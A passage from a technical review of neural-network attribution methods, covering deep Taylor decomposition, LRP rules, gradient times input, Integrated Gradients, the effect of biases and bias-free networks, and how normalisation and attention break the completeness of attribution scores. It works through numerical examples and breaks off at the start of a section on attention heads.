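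Deep Taylor decomposition treats c_j as a positive constant. The score is then the output of a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias have been multiplied by c_j. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues calls this a relevance neuron. This scaling doesn't move the neuron's roots or change the proportions in which its score is divided among its inputs. The rules for one neuron therefore work at every layer, and nobody has to compute a root explicitly. The expansion needs only first-order terms because the relevance neuron is linear wherever it is active.

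The factor is often not constant, however. Take a network whose first layer copies two positive inputs and whose second layer is the single neuron from the earlier examples:

h_1 = max(0, x_1), h_2 = max(0, x_2), f = max(0, 2h_1 − h_2).

At (3, 2) the output is 4, and the z+ rule gives all of it to h_1. Dividing this score by h_1 = 3 gives a factor of 4/3. If we hold the factor constant, the copying neuron passes the 4 on to x_1, so x_1 gets 4 and x_2 gets 0. But as long as the top neuron is active, the z+ rule gives h_1 the score 2h_1 − h_2, so the factor is 2 − h_2/h_1. Raising x_2 from 2 to 2.5 lowers the factor from 1.33 to 1.17. The score of h_1 therefore depends on x_2, although h_1 doesn't, and treating the factor as constant removes this dependence.

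With LRP-0, the factor is the derivative of the output with respect to the activation, so it is constant within a linear region. With the z+ rule, inhibition makes the factor vary within a linear region, but it would be constant if the layers above had no negative weights and no biases. Montavon and colleagues argued in 2015 that the factors depend only weakly on the activations below.

They also tried an alternative that doesn't need the assumption. For neurons in a middle layer, they trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict each neuron's score from the activations below. The scores from higher layers enter this predictor as a negative bias, which keeps its neurons off when the higher layers assign no relevance. They could then expand the predictor itself, and the scores add up except for its prediction error.

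The two versions produced heatmaps of similar quality when Montavon and colleagues compared them on the two-digit images, this time using a network with two layers of 400 neurons. Both versions marked the whole digit. Sensitivity analysis and a single expansion around an approximate nearest root gave noisy, incomplete maps and performed poorly with the extra depth. The result supports the constant factor as a practical shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much the factor varies.

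For the ImageNet classifiers CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, a root search required too much computation, so Montavon and colleagues used only the constant factor. The maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin and the flame above some matches, but they assigned much of the score for a scooter to the busy street behind it. None of these experiments tested whether the map changes with the class being explained. The digit detector had only one output, and the paper shows an explanation of only one class for each ImageNet picture.

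### Do separate expansions leave more room for roots?

A single expansion is reliable only if the root lies in the input's linear region, which can be tiny. Sixt and Landgraf argue that expanding each layer separately does not avoid this restriction. Their first result is that, at any layer, valid roots must lie in the linear region of the part of the network from that layer to the output. The scores at a layer are computed from the layers above, so a kink in those layers also produces a kink in the scores.

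This holds if all the neurons in a layer share one root, but it is too strict if they have separate roots. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron's output is max(0, 2x_1 − x_2), regardless of the second neuron. The first neuron can therefore use the root (−1, −2), with the slope taken from its active side as usual. The second neuron is inactive there, so the root is outside the network's linear region around (3, 2). The expansion is still exact, and the input scores of 8 and −4 add up to the first neuron's output of 4. When discussing a single layer, Sixt and Landgraf themselves allow any point where the neuron is active.

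Deeper networks lose much of this extra freedom in choosing root points, because the factor c_j can change when a neuron in a higher layer switches on or off. An expansion that crosses such a kink is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

### Roots that stay put and roots that move

In a doctoral thesis, Sixt (2024) describes deep Taylor decomposition as either under-constrained or equivalent to gradient times input, depending on whether the root points move when the input changes.

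One variable is enough to see why. Suppose that a layer gives an activation a the score

S(a) = f′(ã) · (a − ã),

where the root ã may depend on a. To divide this score further, the layer below needs its derivative. Let ã′ be the rate at which the root moves as a changes. By the product rule and the chain rule,

S′(a) = (1 − ã′) · f′(ã) + ã′ · f″(ã) · (a − ã).

In a ReLU network, f″ is zero within a linear region, so the second term disappears. If the root also stays put, ã′ is zero and S′ is simply the slope f′. The recursion then multiplies the slopes of successive layers, exactly as backpropagation does, and ends with the gradient of the whole network. Sixt and Landgraf prove the general version. If the roots are locally constant at every layer, the scores are

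R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃),

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature, and R(x̃) is a constant list of scores at the root. If the root is zero and its scores are zero, this is gradient times input. The roots may also jump from one linear region to the next, since the proof only needs them to be constant within each region.

If the roots move, the factor 1 − ã′ can take any value under the theory. The table below compares three ways to choose the root of the top neuron in the copying network. At the input (3, 2), all three give the root (1, 2), so h_1 gets a score of 4 and h_2 gets 0. They differ only in how the root would move if the hidden activations changed.

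| Root of the top neuron | Derivatives of h_1's score with respect to x_1 and x_2 | Root for expanding h_1's score | Scores of x_1 and x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at (1, 2) | 2 and 0 | (1, 2) | 4 and 0 |
| (h_2/2, h_2), the z+ rule | 2 and −1 | (0, 0) | 6 and −2 |
| (r, 2r) with r = 17h_1 − 25h_2 | −32 and 50 | (0, 0) | −96 and 100 |

The score of h_2 is zero at the input, so the input is its own root and h_2 has nothing to pass on.

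The last rule meets the theory's conditions, even though nobody would choose it. Its roots give an output of zero, have no negative entries between the input and the origin, and lie on the edge of the input's linear region. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory is insufficient because moving roots can justify almost any explanation.

The z+ row also shows the effect of the constant factor. An exact recursion with these roots gives 6 and −2. The usual implementation of the z+ rule ignores the movement of the root, so it gives 4 and 0, the same scores as a fixed root would give.

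Moving the roots has this effect only if the hidden neurons also have different roots in the layer below. The scores of h_1 and h_2 always add up to the output, so their derivatives add up to the output's gradient. Expanding both scores around the origin therefore gives total first-order terms of 6 and −2 under all three rules, which is gradient times input again.

### Smooth activations bring in higher derivatives

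A smooth activation function has no kinks, so the root doesn't have to lie in a particular linear region. The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), is a common smooth substitute for the ReLU. Sixt and Landgraf consider using smooth activations to avoid the restriction but find a different problem.

In a smooth network, the term with f″ no longer disappears from S′. Differentiating again at the next layer down brings in the third derivative, and so on, so with n layers the scores can contain derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf point out that nobody knows how such chains behave. Smoothness also means that a first-order expansion leaves a remainder, and a good approximation may need many more terms if the root is far from the input.

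Making softplus more like a ReLU worsens the problem. The version log(1 + e^(βz))/β approaches the ReLU as β grows, but its nth derivative near zero grows like β^(n−1), so the fifth derivative is 10,000 times as large for β = 10 as for β = 1.

Fixed roots would remove the higher derivatives, because the term with f″ contains the factor ã′, which is zero when the root is fixed. The scores would then depend on the slopes at the roots. These can differ from the slopes at the input, so the scores need not equal gradient times input.

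### Where the rules put their roots

Sixt and Landgraf tested 1,000 random inputs and found some roots outside the input's linear region. The network's biases were zero or negative, and they used only inputs with an output above 0.1. They compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Their scores agreed with those of Captum, a standard explanation library, to within 0.00000001.

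For the γ rule with γ = 1, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. The network's output was unchanged at 13.85% of them, although moving to a root is supposed to remove what the neuron detected. The other three rules in the test were LRP-0, the w² rule and the z+ rule.

The 38.7% figure could include some invalid roots, because two separate regions can have the same gradient and a matching root may still be in the wrong region. It could also exclude valid ones, because the comparison uses the gradient of the whole network. The root (−1, −2) in the two-neuron network would fail this comparison despite giving an exact expansion. Sixt and Landgraf's network was small and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the roots always lie in the right region. They expect larger networks to do worse because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially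 with depth, though Hanin and Rolnick found far fewer regions in trained networks than that limit allows.

*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) accepts that roots can lie beyond the locally linear region and proposes optimising the choice of roots. Better placement could reduce the error of each expansion, but it would not determine which of several exact roots gives the right explanation.

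### Explanations that ignore the later layers

Applying the rules through many layers creates a separate problem. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf examined methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, including deep Taylor decomposition, LRP and DeepLIFT. They found that for every method except DeepLIFT, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. Those layers determine which class the network picks, so an explanation that doesn't depend on them can't show why it picked one class over another.

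The cause is easiest to see in the z+ rule, where each neuron passes its score down in nonnegative shares that add up to one. Suppose that every layer has two neurons. In every layer, the first passes 70% of its score to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. The explanation of one class starts with the whole score on the first neuron, and the explanation of another class starts with the whole score on the second. One layer down, the first neuron has 70% of the score for one class and 40% for the other. The gap has fallen from 100 percentage points to 30, and each further layer multiplies it by 0.3. After five layers, the first neuron has 57.2% for one class and 57.0% for the other. In matrix terms, the product of many positive matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting pattern into the same final pattern.

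Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron passes down 150% and −50%, and the second passes down −50% and 150%, the gap doubles at every layer. LRP-0 allows such shares, and on ReLU networks it equals gradient times input, which depends on every layer through the gradient. The finding therefore can't apply to LRP-0 on those networks. It does apply to the z+ rule, which Montavon and colleagues used above the first layer to avoid negative scores.

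LRP's developers had noticed the problem too. In the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues advise using few fully connected layers so that the scores stay connected to the predicted concept. In 2020 Kohlbrenner and colleagues, several of them LRP developers, used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule only in the convolutional layers. With this combination, the explanation did change with the class.

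Sixt and Landgraf consider this only a partial repair. The z+ rule still produces a fixed pattern for the convolutional layers, and LRP-0 can only make parts of it stronger or weaker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, changing the class can adjust the map only on that coarse grid. The repair also relies on convolutional layers mixing little information between distant parts of an image.

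### The dispute over the question-answering test

Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) presented evidence that seemed to contradict the finding. They used computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects, and they knew the location of the object that answered each question. The z+ rule highlighted the right objects particularly well. Arras and colleagues suggested that insensitivity to later layers might dominate only in very deep networks.

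Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, about the same as the original. For 1,000 explanations, they changed either the question or the answer the map was meant to explain. Explaining a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", made no visible difference. Asking a different question clearly changed the maps, and about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range.

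The architecture explains the difference. This network forms 64 × 64 pairs of image positions and attaches a summary of the question to each pair before the later layers process it. The question can therefore influence which positions have strong activations, and the z+ rule assigns more relevance to those positions. The choice of answer enters only at the last layer, where the rule discards this information.

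Both results can be true. The maps locate the object the question is about, which helps check where the network gets its information, but they don't explain the answer. If someone altered the last layers so that the network answered "sphere" for every cube, the maps would look the same. A test that compares the maps only with the correct object's location can't detect this.

### The case for layer-by-layer rules

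The best argument for these rules is that their explanations change gradually as the input changes. In the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues use a network that computes the larger of two positive inputs from their sum and difference, as in the auction example. When the input moves from (2.1, 2) to (2, 2.1), the gradient times input scores jump from 2.1 and 0 to 0 and 2.1, although the output stays at 2.1. The z+ scores change only from 1.1 and 1.0 to 1.0 and 1.1. Gibaru and Nyiri's noise measurements also support this argument, since LRP-0 was the least stable rule on VGG-16.

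Sixt and Landgraf object that the theory doesn't require this stability, because it allows root points to jump at the edge of a region. The stability comes from the particular rule, so the argument for that rule has to include it.

The z+ rule's scores also depend on how the network computes its function. For positive inputs, max(0, x_2) + max(0, x_1 − x_2) also equals the larger input. The z+ rule gives this version scores of 0.1 and 2.0 at (2.1, 2), instead of 1.1 and 1.0. Gradient times input gives 2.1 and 0 for both versions. Someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output may accept the difference, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain the function itself.

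Knowledge about the data can also guide the choice of root. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation* (2016) derives what each rule assumes about noise. LRP-0 assumes that the data contain no noise and that every direction in the input is informative. Suppose a neuron with weights 1 and −1 receives a signal of 2 in its first feature and a disturbance of 5 in both. The input is (7, 5) and the output is 2, because the disturbance cancels. LRP-0 uses zero as the root and gives scores of 7 and −5. The root (5, 5) removes only the signal and gives scores of 2 and 0.

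This is a good reason to prefer one root to another, but it doesn't prevent an explanation from being insensitive to later layers. PatternAttribution, a later method that estimates the direction of the signal from data, is one of the methods that Sixt and colleagues found to have this problem.

In a 2019 overview, Montavon and four co-authors recommended combining LRP-0, LRP-ε and the γ rule in different parts of a network. They gave practical reasons, such as suppressing spurious variations, and advised users to inspect the network's layers and ask people which explanation they understand best. Sixt and Landgraf find these criteria vague and point out that users must still choose the root themselves.

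## How do biases break the equality, and can it be repaired?

A bias stays the same when the input shrinks, so a network with biases doesn't scale with its input, and its gradient times input scores need not add up to the output. The single neuron from the earlier examples shows this once it has a bias of −2:

f(x_1, x_2) = max(0, 2x_1 − x_2 − 2).

At (3, 2) the output is 2. The gradient is (2, −1), so gradient times input gives 6 and −2, which add up to 4. The bias halved the output but left the gradient unchanged, so the scores are the same as for the neuron without a bias.

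The line from (3, 2) to the origin now crosses a kink. At (3t, 2t) the neuron's sum is 4t − 2, which reaches zero at t = 0.5, so the root on this line is (1.5, 1) instead of the origin. Expanding around that root, with the slope from the active side, gives the two inputs contributions of 2 · 1.5 = 3 and −1 · 1 = −1, which add up to the output of 2.

Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline also gives 3 and −1. The gradient is zero on the first half of the path and (2, −1) on the second half, so its average is (1, −0.5). The methods that agreed on networks without biases now fall into two groups:

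| Method, with zero as the reference | Scores at (3, 2) | Sum (the output is 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 and −2 | 4 |
| LRP-0, with the bias included in z_j | 6 and −2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 and −1 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 3 and −1 | 2 |

Biases matter less when they are small compared with the input. At (30, 20), for example, the neuron outputs 38 and the scores add up to 40, an error of about 5%. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) uses the fact that multiplying the input by c has the same effect as dividing every bias by c and multiplying the output by c. At the start of training, when biases are small or zero, a network's output scales almost in proportion to its input except very close to the origin. The region around the origin where scaling fails grows as the biases grow during training.

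### Why negative biases don't rescue the origin

A positive bias causes a different problem, because the origin is then not a root. With a bias of 2 instead of −2, the neuron outputs 6 at (3, 2) and 2 at the origin. It stays active along the whole path between them, so the scores of 6 and −2 add up to exactly the difference of 4. But they leave out the 2 that the neuron outputs at the origin.

Montavon and colleagues therefore proposed keeping all biases at or below zero, which guarantees an output of zero at the origin. Sixt and Landgraf show that this doesn't make the origin a valid root. If every bias is −1, all the neurons are off at the origin, so the gradient there is zero. Any input with a positive output has a nonzero gradient, so it must lie in a different linear region from the origin.

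In the example, expanding around the origin leaves the whole output of 2 in the remainder. The gradient is zero everywhere on the ray through x below t = 0.5, so approaching the origin along that ray doesn't solve the problem the way it did for networks without biases.

For one neuron, a bias at or below zero does guarantee a usable root somewhere between the origin and the input. With two neurons even that can fail. If only the first neuron of the two-neuron network has a bias,

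f(x_1, x_2) = max(0, 2x_1 − x_2 − 2) + max(0, −x_1 + 2x_2),

the output at (3, 2) is 3. The only root on the ray is the origin, but the first neuron switches off halfway there. The gradient near the origin is (−1, 2), so the first-order terms are −3 and 4, and the remainder is 2. Gradient times input gives 3 and 2, which is 2 too much. Integrated Gradients gives 0 and 3.

This network has a usable root away from the ray, at (4/3, 2/3), where both neurons' sums are zero. Expanding around it gives scores of about 1.67 and 1.33, which add to 3. The network scales around this point just as the original did around the origin. A layer with more neurons than inputs usually has no such point, because the boundaries of all its neurons rarely meet at one point.

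### Counting the biases as inputs

One repair keeps the network as it is and gives the biases their own scores. If the input and all the biases in a ReLU network grow by the same factor t, every layer's output grows by t as well. The network is therefore positively homogeneous in the input and the biases together, and Euler's theorem gives

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂f/∂b_j,

where b_j runs over the biases of all layers. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this by treating each bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. For the single neuron, the derivative with respect to the bias is 1, so the bias gets a score of −2, and 6 − 2 − 2 = 2.

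They call the input gradient together with these bias terms the *full-gradient representation*. They introduced it after proving that scores for the input features alone can't have all the properties they wanted. The sum of the bias terms is the extra column in Armenta's matrix.

Full-gradients and Integrated Gradients both account for the whole output, but Full-gradients list the bias contribution of −2 separately. Integrated Gradients divides it between the features, adding −3 to the first feature's score and +1 to the second's, which changes the scores from 6 and −2 to 3 and −1. This division depends on the baseline, which Srinivas and Fleuret consider a reason to give the biases their own scores.

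Their example is the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, where the output is 1 and the gradient is zero. The outer constant gets the full score of 1, and the input gets nothing. This correctly describes the network near x = 2, where the output doesn't depend on the input. But it doesn't explain why the output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline accounts for that difference by giving the input a score of 1.

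Listing the bias terms also reveals changes to the network that don't affect gradient times input. In the network w_1 · max(0, w_0x + b_0) + b_1, the input gradient doesn't depend on b_1, and changing b_0 affects it only if the change switches the neuron on or off. Replacing b_1 with a random number would therefore change the output but not the gradient times input score.

Srinivas and Fleuret extend the formula to other activation functions by adding an *implicit bias*, which is a neuron's output minus the product of its slope and its input. For tanh at 2, the output is about 0.96 and the product is about 0.14, so the implicit bias is about 0.82. Unlike an ordinary bias, it changes with the input. Adding it makes the sum exact for any activation function, but only because it is defined as whatever the gradient term leaves out.

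### The hidden biases of batch normalisation

Many image classifiers have biases that don't appear in their list of bias parameters. *Batch normalisation* is a type of layer that makes training easier by keeping the sums of neurons in a standard range. During training it subtracts the average over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. After training, it uses stored running averages instead of the batch's own statistics. For a stored mean m, a stored standard deviation d, a scale s and a shift c, it computes

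s · (z − m)/d + c = (s/d) · z + (c − s·m/d).

Batch normalisation adds a bias. For example, with a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0.5, the layer computes 0.5z − 1, so its bias is −1. A convolution without its own bias therefore gets one from the batch normalisation that follows it, even if the learned shift is zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones, so deleting only the bias parameters would leave most of the problem in place. A layer that only divides by the stored standard deviation, without subtracting a mean or adding a shift, would not break the equality after training, because it multiplies its input by a fixed number.

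### Drawing the bias terms as a map

A large network has too many bias terms to read as a list. But in a convolutional layer, each channel applies the same filter and bias at every position of the image, so its bias terms form a grid, and each term reflects the small patch around its position.

Srinivas and Fleuret build the *FullGrad* map by adding these grids, one for every channel of every convolutional layer, to the gradient times input scores. Before adding each grid, they take its absolute values, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

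After these steps, the map no longer adds up to the output. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it. Rescaling gives a channel with tiny bias terms as much weight as one with large terms. The map also omits the biases of fully connected layers, because they have no position in the image. The terms would still add up exactly if all biases were included and no absolute values or rescaling were applied.

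Srinivas and Fleuret first tested the map by blackening the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet pictures and measuring the change in the output of a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. If those pixels are unimportant, the output should hardly change. Removing the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest changed the output less than removing those picked by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or two other methods. Srinivas and Fleuret had earlier tried removing the highest-scoring pixels, but several methods then did no better than random removal, probably because scattered black pixels disrupt the network's output by themselves.

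In their second test, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from the small labelled pictures in CIFAR-100 and retrained a classifier on what was left. Accuracy fell the most when FullGrad scored the pixels. Neither comparison included gradient times input with the same processing, so the tests don't show how much of FullGrad's advantage comes from the bias terms.

The third test was to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by removing the pixels that count for 8 and against 3, which requires signed scores. FullGrad did poorly. A version that only enlarged the grids, and so kept the signs, did much better on this test but worse on the first two. Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing the processing to suit the evaluation that matters for the application. That is sensible for a display, but it makes the map's appearance depend on choices the formula doesn't determine.

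### Training without biases

The other repair changes the network. Hesse and colleagues removed the biases from three image classifiers and trained them on ImageNet from scratch. Their ResNet-50 was a variant designed to train without batch normalisation, which would have added biases of its own. The table gives the top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the five highest-scoring classes) and the average difference between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

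| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is true for VGG16, but ResNet-50's share of wrong predictions rises by almost a fifth, from 7.44% to 8.88%. They suggest that a network without biases compensates by learning to average within its layers, but they didn't test this. They trained only one network per setting, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

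To measure the difference between the two methods, Hesse and colleagues divided each pixel's difference by the size of its Integrated Gradients score and averaged the results. Pixels with scores close to zero can dominate this average, so a difference of 93.8% doesn't mean that the two maps look almost unrelated. Without biases the difference should be exactly zero, and they attribute the difference they still measured to the numerical approximation of the integral.

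### Are the scores better without biases?

Hesse and colleagues then tested the scores on the AlexNet without biases by blurring more and more of each image. For the first two columns of results below, they kept the pixels with the most positive or the most negative scores and recorded the class score. For the last two, they ranked pixels by absolute score, kept or removed the highest-ranked ones, and recorded the accuracy.

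| Method | Gradients needed | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower is better) | Keep important (higher is better) | Remove important (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Expected Gradients, one baseline | 1 | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
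| Random scores | 0 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

Gradient times input matches Integrated Gradients, as expected. It clearly beats the other two methods that need only one gradient, except in the last column, where the plain gradient does slightly better.

On the ordinary AlexNet, Integrated Gradients did better on all four measures, with 7.57, 1.67, 25.22 and 11.12. Results from two different networks are hard to compare, since even random scores did slightly differently on them, but these results are no evidence that removing the biases improved the best available explanation. Removing them did reduce the computation from 128 gradients to one. Hesse and colleagues reported no result for gradient times input on the ordinary AlexNet, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that method improved.

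Needing less computation matters most when the scores are part of training. Hesse and colleagues used health records with 118 attributes per person to predict who would be alive ten years later. They trained a network on each of 200 random samples of 100 records and penalised it for spreading its scores over many attributes. Gradient times input on a network without biases gave better predictions than any other method that needed one gradient. Expected Gradients needed about 32 baselines to match it, and did slightly better with more. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using 32 baselines took about 130 times as long per training step, 1.12 seconds instead of 0.0086.

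Hesse and colleagues name two limitations. The reference is fixed at zero, and an all-zero input gives an output of zero, which may not suit the task. They recommend checking whether a particular model can do without biases before relying on the method.

A later benchmark gives stronger evidence that the scores themselves improve. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) first fine-tuned each network on images with missing patches, so that a blank patch wouldn't be unfamiliar. They then divided each image into 16 patches and replaced one patch at a time with zeros. They measured how well the ranking of patches by total attribution score agreed with the ranking by how much each deletion lowered the class score. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

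Hesse and colleagues found that on an ordinary ResNet-50, gradient times input reached an agreement of only 0.07, compared with 0.196 for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Removing batch normalisation raised the agreement for every method they examined, and removing the remaining biases raised it further for almost all of them. The results for VGG-16 were similar. Hesse and colleagues can't say whether removing batch normalisation helps because it removes hidden biases or because the normalisation itself is harmful.

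The improvement came with lower classification accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy was 76.12% with batch normalisation, 75.81% without it, and 73.51% without any biases. Across all the models in the benchmark, more accurate models tended to have less accurate explanations.

### What a network can't learn without biases

A large enough ReLU network with biases can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) point out in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that a network without biases can compute only positively homogeneous functions. The score of such a network has the same sign at x and at 2x, so a bias-free network of any depth can't separate points near the origin from points further out in the same direction.

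Networks without biases are even more limited if they have only one hidden layer. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, their output is a linear function plus a weighted sum of absolute values, which don't change when the input changes sign. If the target function is odd, meaning f(−x) = −f(x), the absolute values must cancel, leaving only the linear part. These networks therefore can't compute any nonlinear odd function, while deeper networks without biases can compute some.

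Zhang and colleagues also prove that, if the target function is odd and the inputs are symmetric around zero, these shallow networks learn like linear models, only more slowly. A small experiment in which gradient times input works well on such a network may therefore be testing little more than a linear model.

Removing biases seems to hurt image classification less, because halving a photograph's contrast usually doesn't change which object it shows. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022) compares networks with and without biases along two directions in the input space. Only the network with biases could fit the data along a ray from the origin, but both could in the other direction. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) proves that two-layer networks without biases can't approximate every function, but finds that they classify standard image datasets about as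 well as those with biases.

Adding an input that always equals 1 would remove the restriction, because the network could carry that constant to any layer and use it as a bias. Gradient times input would still be complete. The extra input's score would equal the sum of all the bias terms in the full-gradient formula, so the two repairs would give the same result.

### Denoisers and wrapped networks

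Recent work on networks without biases comes mostly from image denoising, where doubling the brightness of both an image and its noise should double the brightness of the cleaned image. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) removes all biases from a modern convolutional design, building on denoisers that Mohan and colleagues introduced. Each pixel of the cleaned image is exactly a weighted sum of the noisy pixels, and gradient times input, applied to that pixel, gives the terms of the sum.

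*Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) gets the scaling property by putting a wrapper around an existing network, which can keep its biases and batch normalisation. A simple version divides the input by a measure of its size, runs the network, and multiplies the output by the same number. The result is positively homogeneous whatever the inner network computes, so gradient times input is complete for the wrapped network.

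For the neuron with the bias of −2 and positive inputs, if the size is defined as (x_1 + x_2)/5, which equals 1 at (3, 2), the wrapped neuron computes max(0, 1.6x_1 − 1.4x_2). Its output at (3, 2) is still 2, and the scores are 4.8 and −2.8. With x_1/3 as the size, the output is again 2, but the scores are 4 and −2. The wrapper replaces the constant bias with a term that depends on the features, and the choice of size determines how that term is divided among their scores. The wrapper also changes the network's output for inputs whose size is not 1.

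Removing biases restores the equality only if everything else in the network scales proportionally with its input. Golden (2025) notes in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* that many openly available language models have no biases in their linear layers. Multiplying their gradients by their inputs still doesn't reproduce their outputs, because their attention, activation and normalisation layers don't scale this way.

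## What happens with attention, normalisation and other layers that do not scale proportionally?

Language models contain layers that multiply two quantities, layers that divide their input by its own size, and curved activation functions. For products and normalisation, Euler's theorem gives the exact difference between the sum of the scores and the output.

### Totals of twice the output, or of zero

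For a function that is positively homogeneous of degree k, meaning that f(tx) = t^k f(x) for every t > 0, Euler's theorem becomes

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(x) = k · f(x).

The left side is the rate at which the output changes as the whole input grows in proportion.

The function x_1 · max(0, x_2) has degree 2. At (3, 2) it behaves like the earlier product x_1x_2, with an output of 6 and a score of 6 for each feature. Setting either feature alone to zero removes the whole output, so each score is correct as a measure of that feature's individual effect. But the scores add up to 12 because their sum counts the same output twice.

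Dividing the input by its length gives a function of degree 0, so scaling the input up does not change the output. For example, x_1/||x|| is 0.6 at both (3, 4) and (6, 8). At (3, 4), the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the gradient times input scores are 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero.

Dividing the scores by k makes them sum to the output for any k except 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline performs this division for this product. When k is 0, the scores sum to zero whatever the output is, so no rescaling can correct the total.

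Degrees multiply when layers are applied in sequence. Two successive products give degree 4, while a single normalisation that everything passes through makes the whole network degree 0. Skip connections add terms of different degrees. For x_1 + x_1/||x|| at (3, 4), the output is 3.6, but the scores of 3.384 and −0.384 add up to 3, which is only the skip connection's contribution.

In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove versions of both results for networks with biases, counting the biases as inputs, as Srinivas and Fleuret do. If two functions are complete in this sense, the scores for their product add up to twice the product, and those for their quotient add up to zero.

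### Smooth activations have no degree

For a positively homogeneous function of one variable, slope times input, divided by output, equals the degree. For a smooth activation function such as softplus, this ratio varies with the input. At an input of 1, softplus outputs 1.313, but slope times input is only 0.731. At an input of 0, it outputs 0.693, but slope times input is 0.

The GELU, a common activation function in transformers, multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. At z = 1 the GELU outputs 0.841, but slope times input gives 1.083. At z = −1 the output is −0.159, but slope times input is 0.083, which has the wrong sign. At z = 3 the output is 2.996 and slope times input is 3.036. They nearly agree because the GELU there is close to the line y = z, which passes through the origin.

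Treating Φ(z) as a constant makes the GELU's slope equal to Φ(z), so slope times input is exactly the output. The same approach works for the SiLU, which multiplies z by a sigmoid of z. LRP-0 has the same effect because it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. Softplus has no such factor at 0, because its output there is nonzero even though its input is zero.

### Normalisation removes almost the whole total

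A *transformer*, the architecture behind current language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. Along the way it normalises them. A LayerNorm subtracts the average of the list from each number and divides by the standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε).

The small constant ε in LayerNorm prevents division by zero. The layer usually also applies a learned scale and shift. Unlike batch normalisation after training, LayerNorm computes its divisor from the current input, so scaling the input also scales the divisor, and the two effects cancel.

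To find where a transformer loses completeness, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrite gradient times input as a rule for a single layer. If R(y_j) is the score of the layer's output j, its input i gets

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i / y_j) · R(y_j).

Gradient times input follows the chain rule, with each derivative multiplied by its activation. If every layer preserves the sum of these products, the whole network does too. A layer that is homogeneous of degree k multiplies the sum by k.

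For LayerNorm, without the learned scale and shift, they find

Σ_i R(x_i) = ε / (ε + Var(x)) · Σ_i R(y_i).

With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, about a millionth of the total remains. The individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative scores can cancel, as 0.384 and −0.384 do.

Integrated Gradients is still complete in theory here, but its scores depend heavily on the small constant ε. For a function of degree 0, the gradient at αx is 1/α times the gradient at x, so the part of the path near zero dominates the scores. This helps explain why *Jacobian Scopes* found such large gradients near the baseline in language models. If we add ε = 0.00001 under the square root in x_1/||x||, the exact Integrated Gradients scores at (3, 4) are 3.31 and −2.71. With ε ten times smaller, they are 3.75 and −3.15. Both pairs add up to 0.6.

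Numerical averaging also does not preserve the sum. With ε = 0.00001, averaging over 50 evenly spaced points gives a total near 0 if the points include the input but not the baseline, and about 19 if they include the baseline but not the input. Mehri and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps can avoid this instability.

### Attention counts the tokens more than once

An *attention head* passes information between tokens by taking weighted averages:

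y_j = Σ_i p_ij x_i.

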